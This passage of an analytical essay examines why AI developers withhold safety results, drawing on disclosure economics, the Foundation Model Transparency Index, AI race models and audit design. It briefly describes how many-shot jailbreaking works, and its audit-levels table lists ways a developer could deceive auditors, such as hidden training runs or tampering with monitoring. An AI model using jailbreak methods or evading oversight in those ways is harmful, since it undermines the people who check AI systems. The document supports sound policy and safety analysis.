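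Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If both reason as the theory assumes, the sender shows every number above 1, and a receiver who sees nothing guesses 1.

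Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. A sender with a 2, for example, gains by hiding it whenever the receiver would guess higher than 2. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders stayed silent because they expected this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

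This is good evidence that how receivers interpret silence can by itself stop unraveling, because the game removed most of the other obstacles. Senders could show their number for free but could not fake it, and receivers knew that senders had seen it. It is weaker evidence about professional buyers, who have more at stake and can ask questions.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked suspicion of silence when they did not get repeated feedback. A receiver who sees the hidden number after each round can learn that silence usually meant a low number. AI buyers seldom get such feedback. A firm that buys a model whose misuse test results are unpublished will probably never learn them. A column on VoxEU, a website about economic policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. One way is to list the questions each company has left unanswered.

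### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have made such a list since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that build foundation models (large models that can serve as the basis for many products). A company gets one point for each of 100 items that it discloses about its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 34 items concern the resources used to build the model (mainly data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

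The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether the news is good or bad. A company that published a terrible result on a test for dangerous abilities would earn the same point as one that published an excellent result. The Index can therefore show how much companies disclose, but it cannot show whether the silent ones are less safe.

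It does deal with part of Dye's problem. A company that lacks a figure because a supplier holds it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. This distinguishes some companies that don't have the information from those that are withholding it.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 figure is rounded to 40 in the paper's abstract and to 41 on the Index's website. The 2024 and 2025 scores come from different questions put to different companies, so the 17-point fall does not by itself show a collapse in disclosure.

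*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 items as the first edition. For 2025 the researchers kept nine of those items, revised 36 and replaced the other 55 with new ones. Many of the revised items were stricter. For example, one item had given a point for any clear description of several of a model's capabilities, but the revised version required a list of the capabilities that the developer had specifically trained the model to have.

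The group of companies also changed. Scores for the nine companies included in both years fell by about 6 points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by 8.5 points, from about 49 to 41. The remaining 3 points or so came from the departure of companies that had scored relatively well in 2024. So about two-thirds of the fall came from changes in which companies were scored, rather than from any company becoming less open.

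Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, since the returning companies faced the new items too. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which can lower a score because a company can include facts that no outsider could find. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as many points as reports written by companies. Part of that gap probably reflects a general reluctance to disclose, because the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six items that depend on something already public, such as a log of changes to the model. They averaged 4.6 points on those items, and the others averaged 3.5.

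Some companies did disclose less over time. Wan and colleagues found that Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published no such list, and no technical report, for Llama 4. OpenAI described how it caught and banned people who broke its rules in the system card for GPT-4, but wrote much less about this in the card for its later o3 model. Two of the nine companies raised their scores, Writer from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95.

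Willingness to take part fell further than the scores did. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. Refusing to submit a report is itself a kind of silence, and the average score leaves out companies that refused unless the researchers scored them anyway.

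These are still the latest scores. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report from October, describes the Index as in its third edition. The scores are based on 2025 models, such as Grok 3, Claude 4 and o3, which newer models have replaced.

### Who stays silent, and about what

If unraveling worked fully, nearly every company would score high. In 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the Index team, reports that those two companies shared no information about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them.

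The total is a poor guide to disclosure about safety, because much of it concerns matters such as training data and energy use. Ten of the 100 items deal directly with the model's risks and with safeguards, including protection against theft of the model. Counting only those changes the order considerably:

| Company | Total score (out of 100) | Points on risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
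| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

OpenAI's total score is about half of Writer's, but OpenAI discloses more about risks and safeguards. That comparison rests on only ten items, and other parts of the Index also touch on safety, such as whether a company has published the level of risk at which it would not release a model.

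Companies were much more likely to publish tests of their models' capabilities than tests of their risks. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and no company gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests. This is roughly what one would expect if companies publish flattering results and buyers do not punish them for omitting the rest. The Index does not show whether the nine companies that did not publish risk results at release had bad results, found publication too costly or had run no tests that met the standard.

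Wan and colleagues attribute the wide range of scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, because some companies disclose almost everything on a topic while others in the same industry disclose nothing. But companies in the same industry can face different disclosure costs and different buyers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is small for frontier AI, so it may have given away less of commercial value by describing how it built the model. The companies whose models probably took the most computing power to train were also the most secretive about it, which fits Verrecchia's account of why firms withhold information that competitors can use.

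The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored 68 on average, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers scored 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. The comparison is fragile, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

Asking every company the same question seems to produce some answers. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models against theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their measures. The two groups are not identical, but Wan and colleagues say the Index prompted some new disclosures.

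The largest American developers have surprisingly similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and all five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that works on the safety of frontier AI. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinated its members' answers.

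In the unraveling argument, every developer gains by separating itself from the ones below it, all the way up the scale. If this explanation is right, a company instead gains from disclosure only until it is safely out of last place, and then it stops disclosing more. The explanation is plausible but untested, and five companies of similar size and business could have similar scores simply because they face similar costs. They are also less alike than their totals suggest. On the ten items about risks and safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven points, Amazon five, Google three and Meta one.

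## Why developers keep safety results private

A developer that publishes no risk results may be hiding bad ones, but it may also have reasons to withhold good ones. Some of these reasons protect the public, while others protect only the company. Several justify withholding a result from the public, but not from an auditor or regulator who has promised confidentiality.

### Details that help attackers

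A developer that publishes the exact wording that defeated its safeguards gives that wording to criminals as well as customers. Computer security engineers have argued about this problem for decades, and Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the engineers' experience to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. The paper concedes that hiding how a system works can make its flaws harder to find. But the flaws remain, and a company that relies mainly on secrecy may feel safer than it is. Auguste Kerckhoffs made a similar point in 1883, when he wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design.

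The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. Anthropic did something similar in April 2024 with "many-shot jailbreaking", a way to get harmful answers from a model by filling a long request with invented examples of an assistant giving such answers. It briefed other developers before it published the method.

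Coordinated disclosure works less well when there is no fix. If a model gives correct instructions during a test for making a poison, those instructions will be just as dangerous in ten years, so the public is better off if the developer never publishes them. But this does not justify hiding that the model gave the instructions, or how often. A criminal might use that figure to choose a model, but he could also find out which one to use by trying several.

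### Trade secrets

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. The report also described at length the risks testers found, so a developer can publish safety results without explaining how it built the model.

The conflict between a developer's interest and the public's is sharper when the secret is a safeguard. For example, a developer might work for a year on a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. If it publishes the details, rivals can build the same filter at much lower cost. The developer loses an advantage, but the public gains because more models have the filter. However, developers may spend less on the next safeguard if they expect rivals to copy it.

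Competitors could copy a safety filter if its developer published the design, which is a reason to withhold the design from them and therefore from the public. It is a weak reason to withhold the design from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, unless the auditor also works for a rival and might pass ideas to them. It is an even weaker reason to withhold results, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build a filter from knowing that it missed 3 of 1,000 attacks.

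### A poor comparison with competitors

Thorough testing can make a developer look worse than a careless rival. Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 harmful requests. One developer tests its model with 900 requests and has a 91% chance of finding no failures. The other uses 90,000 requests and finds about nine. If both publish only the number of failures, buyers will probably prefer the developer that ran fewer tests.

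Even with identical tests, it may not be obvious which model did better. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025. On questions that tend to make models invent facts, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. A hospital might prefer the refusals and a novelist might not, but newspapers could easily turn such results into a ranking.

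A developer can gain from withholding safety results whether the comparison it avoids is fair or unfair, and outsiders cannot tell which it is avoiding. Embarrassment does not justify withholding results from anyone, and a developer can answer an unfair comparison by publishing how many test requests it used and how it chose them.

### Evidence for future lawsuits

A court deciding whether a company was careful will consider what the company knew. If a developer's own test showed before release that a model sometimes encouraged self-harm, a victim's lawyer can use the result to argue that the developer knew of the danger and sold the model anyway.

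AI companies already face lawsuits about their testing. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged, among other things, that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. Developers who withhold results for fear of a lawsuit are unlikely to admit it, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

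Companies can also be sued for staying silent about risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites lawsuits over undisclosed dangers in drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), a study of capital markets, finds that when companies risk being sued for hiding bad news, they also disclose less good news. The threat of lawsuits makes silence more reassuring, so a company with good news has less need to disclose it. AI buyers have less reason to be reassured by silence unless developers face a similar threat.

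Fear of lawsuits explains why a company would keep a safety result private, but it does not justify the secrecy, which deprives victims of evidence and buyers of a warning and benefits only the company and its shareholders. Secrecy also gives the company little protection, because a court can order it to hand over internal documents, so the company is less exposed to lawsuits if it never runs the test.

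### Choosing not to know

Laws that require developers to publish their safety results may lead some developers not to look for problems, because they would have to disclose any they found.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers treat silence as bad news, so the seller may as well test and hope for a good result. When sellers must by law publish any results they have, a silent seller must not have tested. Buyers then no longer treat its silence as bad news, so it can skip testing without being penalized.

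Their paper treated testing as free. Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994) observed that firms also have more reason to pay for information if they can keep it to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell then found that this extra testing could make society better off, even though firms would hide the bad results.

A simple version of their model shows how. Suppose an AI system costs nothing to supply and is equally likely to cause its buyer an expected harm of 0 or 40, but nobody knows which without a test. Buyers would value a harmless system at anywhere from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and the developer sets the most profitable price. The developer then earns 25 per potential buyer if buyers know the system is harmless, 9 if they know it is harmful, and 16 if nobody knows.

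If the developer must publish its result, testing gives it an average profit of (25 + 9)/2 = 17, only 1 more than it earns without testing. It will test only if the test costs less than 1 per potential buyer. If publication is voluntary, buyers expect developers to test and treat one that publishes nothing as harmful. An untested developer then earns 9 and a tested one earns 17 on average, so a developer would pay up to 8 per potential buyer for the test.

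The total benefit to the developer and its buyers, after the cost of the test, is as follows:

| Cost of the test | Publication required | Publication voluntary |
|---:|---|---|
| 0.5 | Developer tests; benefit 25.0 | Developer tests; benefit 25.0 |
| 1.2 | No test; benefit 24.0 | Developer tests; benefit 24.3 |
| 3.0 | No test; benefit 24.0 | Developer tests; benefit 22.5 |

If the test costs 1.2, the voluntary rule is better because the developer runs a worthwhile test that the mandatory rule would discourage. The voluntary rule is worse if the test costs 3, because the developer then tests mainly to avoid buyers' suspicion, and the information is worth less than the test costs.

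The table relies on three assumptions. The first is that testing changes what buyers know but not how safe the product is. An AI developer also tests to find faults it can repair before release, and it still has that reason to test when it must publish the results. The second is that the product harms only its buyers. A frontier model may also harm other people, who would benefit from a warning, and the table does not count that benefit. The third is that the developer has no idea of the result before it tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have prior suspicions, buyers will take a decision not to test as a bad sign, which gives firms less reason to avoid testing.

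They also assume at first that the firm does not pay for the harm. If the law makes firms pay only when they were careless, the results are essentially the same, because firms take enough care to avoid paying. If firms must always compensate buyers in full, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers no longer need to worry about the risk and firms include the cost of compensation in the price. Requiring full compensation is little help with a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because the developer could not pay the full amount.

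A government could require developers to run safety tests as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell think mandatory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubt that it can. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Similarly, a developer could satisfy a vague rule about testing whether its models help with cyberattacks with an afternoon's work.

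A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran, how long they spent testing and which common tests they skipped, since no developer can claim not to know these things. The argument against mandatory disclosure is therefore strongest for new or unusual risks, where a regulator does not yet know which tests to ask for. For well-known risks, it is a better argument for requiring testing as well as disclosure.

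### What rivals learn from each other

A developer may also keep results private so that competitors do not learn how far ahead or behind it is. The developer gains if this stops a rival from catching up. Whether the public also gains depends on how the rival would have reacted to the results.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The parameter *e* measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

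If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. It chooses a safety level equal to the lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety is only 0.3, because any more caution would give the second team a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| How much teams mind losing (*e*) | Highest capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
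|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, sharing capability information doubles the risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. In the last row, sharing lowers the risk. Teams there mind losing less, so a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to be completely safe, and the leader can see that it has such a lead when capabilities are public.

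Sharing the prize is one way to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a promise to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes, and finds that firms would rarely want to withdraw the promise after learning each other's capabilities.

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allowed for luck. In its model of two competing states, the chance of winning rises with the size of the lead, at a rate called decisiveness. In one example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Below 6, luck matters enough that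 a close rival gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, so public information is safer.

The Cold War illustrates the model. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so it built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed a close competitor and accelerated the space race. These examples show that information about a rival could plausibly slow a race or speed it up, but not which is more common.

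In both models, each side chooses its safety once and cannot respond to the other. The result changes when rivals can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they advance only up to a limit, because a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. But faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first when the firm is only moderately confident that the rival is rational.

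In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when competing firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, a disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm can agree to advance no faster than safety research, and threaten to race if its rival breaks the agreement. The threat is weaker if a firm can develop a model in secret, because the firm will have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out.

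Their formulas show how much secrecy an agreement can survive. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Advancing at top speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, and firms discount future profit at 30% a year. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, then:

- Below a risk of 10% a year, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown at all.
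- At 10.5%, they can sustain one if new models stay hidden for no more than about six months.
- At 12%, models can stay hidden for up to about 2.4 years.
- From 15%, they can sustain a slowdown however long models stay hidden.

With these illustrative inputs, secrecy matters most at intermediate levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Even then, firms might race for other reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of impatience from the effects of harm to others and competition for the prize.

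All these results concern capability or development speed, so they do not show that publishing safety practices makes a race more dangerous. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. Players' odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after they saw a rival choose it as after they saw a safe choice.

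News about a rival's behavior may therefore encourage similar behavior, whether careful or careless. The evidence is tentative because the experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses, and this finding came from a later analysis of 338 participants. All players could see their rival's choices, so the game does not show what would have happened if those choices had been secret.

Some safety results also reveal capability. The public can learn of a danger from a high score on a hacking test, and competitors can learn how capable the model is. A report that a developer tested its model for six weeks and delayed the release to fix a fault reveals much less about capability. Fear of a race may justify keeping an unreleased model's exact score from the public, but it is a poor reason to hide the safeguards. It is an even poorer reason to hide the score from an evaluator, who could tell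 each side whether the other is keeping to an agreement.

### Late and missing reports

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short version of a system card, 22 days later, on 16 April. Google explained that the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

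The label "experimental" can fairly describe a small trial. It is less convincing when the public can pay to use the model, because users face the same risks whatever the company calls the release. The label also lets the developer decide when its own promise to publish applies. A short delay in publishing probably occurs because the company finished the model before the report and did not want to wait. The motives for secrecy do not explain such a delay very well, since the company publishes the information in the end.

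Incident reports can also be late. In one case, an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, so the delay until then was a failure to detect the incident rather than a decision to conceal it. The company then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, reporting the incident on 10 September.

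A company may need some of that time to find out what happened. But the usual reasons for secrecy apply mainly to public disclosure. A private warning to the government would not have helped attackers or revealed trade secrets to competitors, and it could have given the people responsible for the portal more time to protect it.

### Limits on what outside testers publish

A developer can also control results it did not produce. Outside testers often need early access to a model, and the developer can make them sign a contract to get it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR added that its other published reports had not required such approval.

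A developer has a legitimate interest in checking that a tester's report does not reveal a trade secret or an unrepaired flaw. But a right to approve the whole text would also let the developer block conclusions it dislikes. Even if the developer never does so, testers who want access to the next model have a reason to soften what they write. Readers see only the approved reports, so they cannot tell whether a missing report means that nobody tested the model or that the developer refused permission to publish.

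Testers without a contract can publish what they like, but they have less access and take other risks. Hall and colleagues warn that unclear and inconsistent company policies still leave AI researchers exposed when they report flaws. A better contract could be modeled on coordinated disclosure. The developer could ask the tester to remove specific secrets and wait a fixed number of days while it repairs a flaw, but the tester would decide what to conclude and could publish after that period.

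## What an independent audit adds to a developer's own claims

An auditor's confirmation gives buyers one reason to believe a developer's safety report. But audits are slow and expensive, and a developer can also make its claims more believable in other ways.

### Five grounds for believing a safety claim

Sometimes buyers have only the developer's word. One section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the danger that AI systems will take over much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic judged this risk to be low for the models it had in mid-July, but it published the report with parts removed, so readers could not check the judgement. A careless developer could have made the same claim, so the claim alone should change a buyer's mind very little.

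A developer's claim is more credible if somebody could catch the developer lying. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. These models were available to the public, so an outsider could run similar tests and contradict the result. The check would be imperfect because both companies had relaxed some of the usual safeguards for their tests.

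A developer can also do something expensive that a careless rival would not copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes how a degree can persuade employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful. This works only if studying is harder for less able people. In the earlier example, buyers pay 100 for a system they believe is safe and 40 for one they believe is unsafe, so a reputation for safety is worth 60. If a signal costs every developer 50, unsafe developers will buy it too, and if it costs every developer 70, nobody will. Buyers learn something only if the signal costs the unsafe developer more, for example 70 when the safe one pays 50.

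Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This investment fails Spence's test because a careless company could spend the same amount on projects that achieve little. Opening internal records to outsiders comes closer to passing. Every developer that does so gives up staff time, but one with something to hide also risks exposure. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes, and a damaging report could have been very costly then. The signal would have been stronger if Anthropic had not kept the right to remove confidential information from METR's report.

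A binding commitment is a promise that the developer would be worse off for breaking. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, contains one. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI would find it awkward to go back on this, because Apollo could point to the agreement. But the commitment covers only what Apollo may say, so buyers cannot infer from it that OpenAI's models are safe.

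The remaining reason to believe a developer's claims is a third party's finding. METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. Readers of the public report could not have found this out themselves. They still have to trust that METR is competent, saw enough and was free to disagree.

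### What each level of audit can rule out

An auditor who tests a model for three weeks and one who spends three years inside the company may both report finding no serious problems. To help readers distinguish such reports, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident the auditor can be, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

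| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception that could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test records; release decisions; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Hidden training runs; long-running or sophisticated fraud |
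| 3: high | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That well-studied encryption methods have no unknown flaws | Only entirely new methods of evasion |

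At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would not know if the developer had another, more dangerous model. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. This could expose a developer that ran a test many times and published only the best result. It could also reveal some of the hidden cuts in safety spending described earlier, because the auditor sees how the company decided to release the model.

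Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead readers about the developer. A developer may have many models and show the auditor only the safest. It may give a model new tools or loosen its filters after the audit. Combining components that are each safe may create a dangerous system. A developer may also protect its public product well but leave the model easy to steal, and at least two frontier developers have had research stolen.

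In January 2026, the best practice was at level 1. Brundage and his co-authors expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought that with prompt investment they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in safety over five years, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than access and technical methods.

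Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that could gain business if audits became normal: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers; UL Solutions, which tests products; and the AI Underwriting Company, which deals with insurance for AI. Readers can judge for themselves whether the levels make sense, but they are less able to check the estimates of cost and readiness, so those estimates deserve more caution.

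### Why a certifier may reveal very little

An auditor may tell the public little of what it learns. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that under certain conditions a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard.

The earlier example with scores from 0 to 100 shows why. Buyers again pay each developer what they believe its score to be, and a single certifier can measure every score. If the certifier publishes exact scores and charges 25, developers above 50 pay and those below stay silent. The certifier then earns an average of 12.5 per developer in the market, the most it could earn with any fee.

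Now suppose that the certifier gives the same certificate, with no score, to every developer that pays. If buyers assume that a developer without a certificate is at 0, every developer will pay almost 50 for one, because certified systems sell at the average of 50 and the rest sell for nothing. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. Buyers' suspicion of silent developers would otherwise have forced developers to disclose, but here it leads them to pay the certifier instead.

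In this example, even the worst system does its buyer no harm. If some systems were worth less than nothing to buyers, the certifier would set a minimum standard to exclude them, because that would raise the average value of the systems it certifies and therefore the fee it could charge.

Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can instead lead to full disclosure. A rival could charge 10 to publish exact scores. A developer whose system is worth 90 would then keep 80 instead of almost nothing, so it would switch. That would lower the average value of the systems with the plain certificate, and the next best developers would switch too.

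A certifier can be useful even when it reveals less than it knows. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) model a seller that chooses the quality of its product in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*. They found that a certifier gives the seller a reason to choose higher quality, though not as high as if buyers had full information.

In practice, certifiers often withhold details. *Coarse Grades*, a study of why certifiers report so little, notes that organisations such as Underwriters Laboratory, which award a pass or a fail, usually keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the figures. Certifiers may withhold details to encourage participation as well as to increase profit. A developer that would score 55 might accept a "pass"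 certificate but refuse to take part if the certifier would publish the score.

### When the developer chooses its auditor

The certifier in Lizzeri's model reveals little but reports truthfully. A certifier that competes for clients may also be tempted to give them better results than they deserve, because a developer can hire the most lenient certifier.

Credit rating agencies face a temptation to be lenient, because many earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the staff who handled the business of rating them. The size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared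 two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Both results are what one would expect if agencies were lenient to keep clients, though neither directly shows a company shopping for a better rating.

The risk that auditors become dependent on the companies they audit may be greater in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues blame the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard partly on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI can hardly avoid relying on a few clients. Even an auditor that works for free depends on developers for access. METR took no payment to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release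 in September 2026, but it needed Anthropic's permission.

An auditor may also have other business with the developer. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate its safety, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if its evaluation is harsh. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial ties to those companies.

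### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that better incentives can make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

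Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. So despite the rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

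Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants, chosen at random, kept the old system and 233 had a new one, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
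- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the audit.
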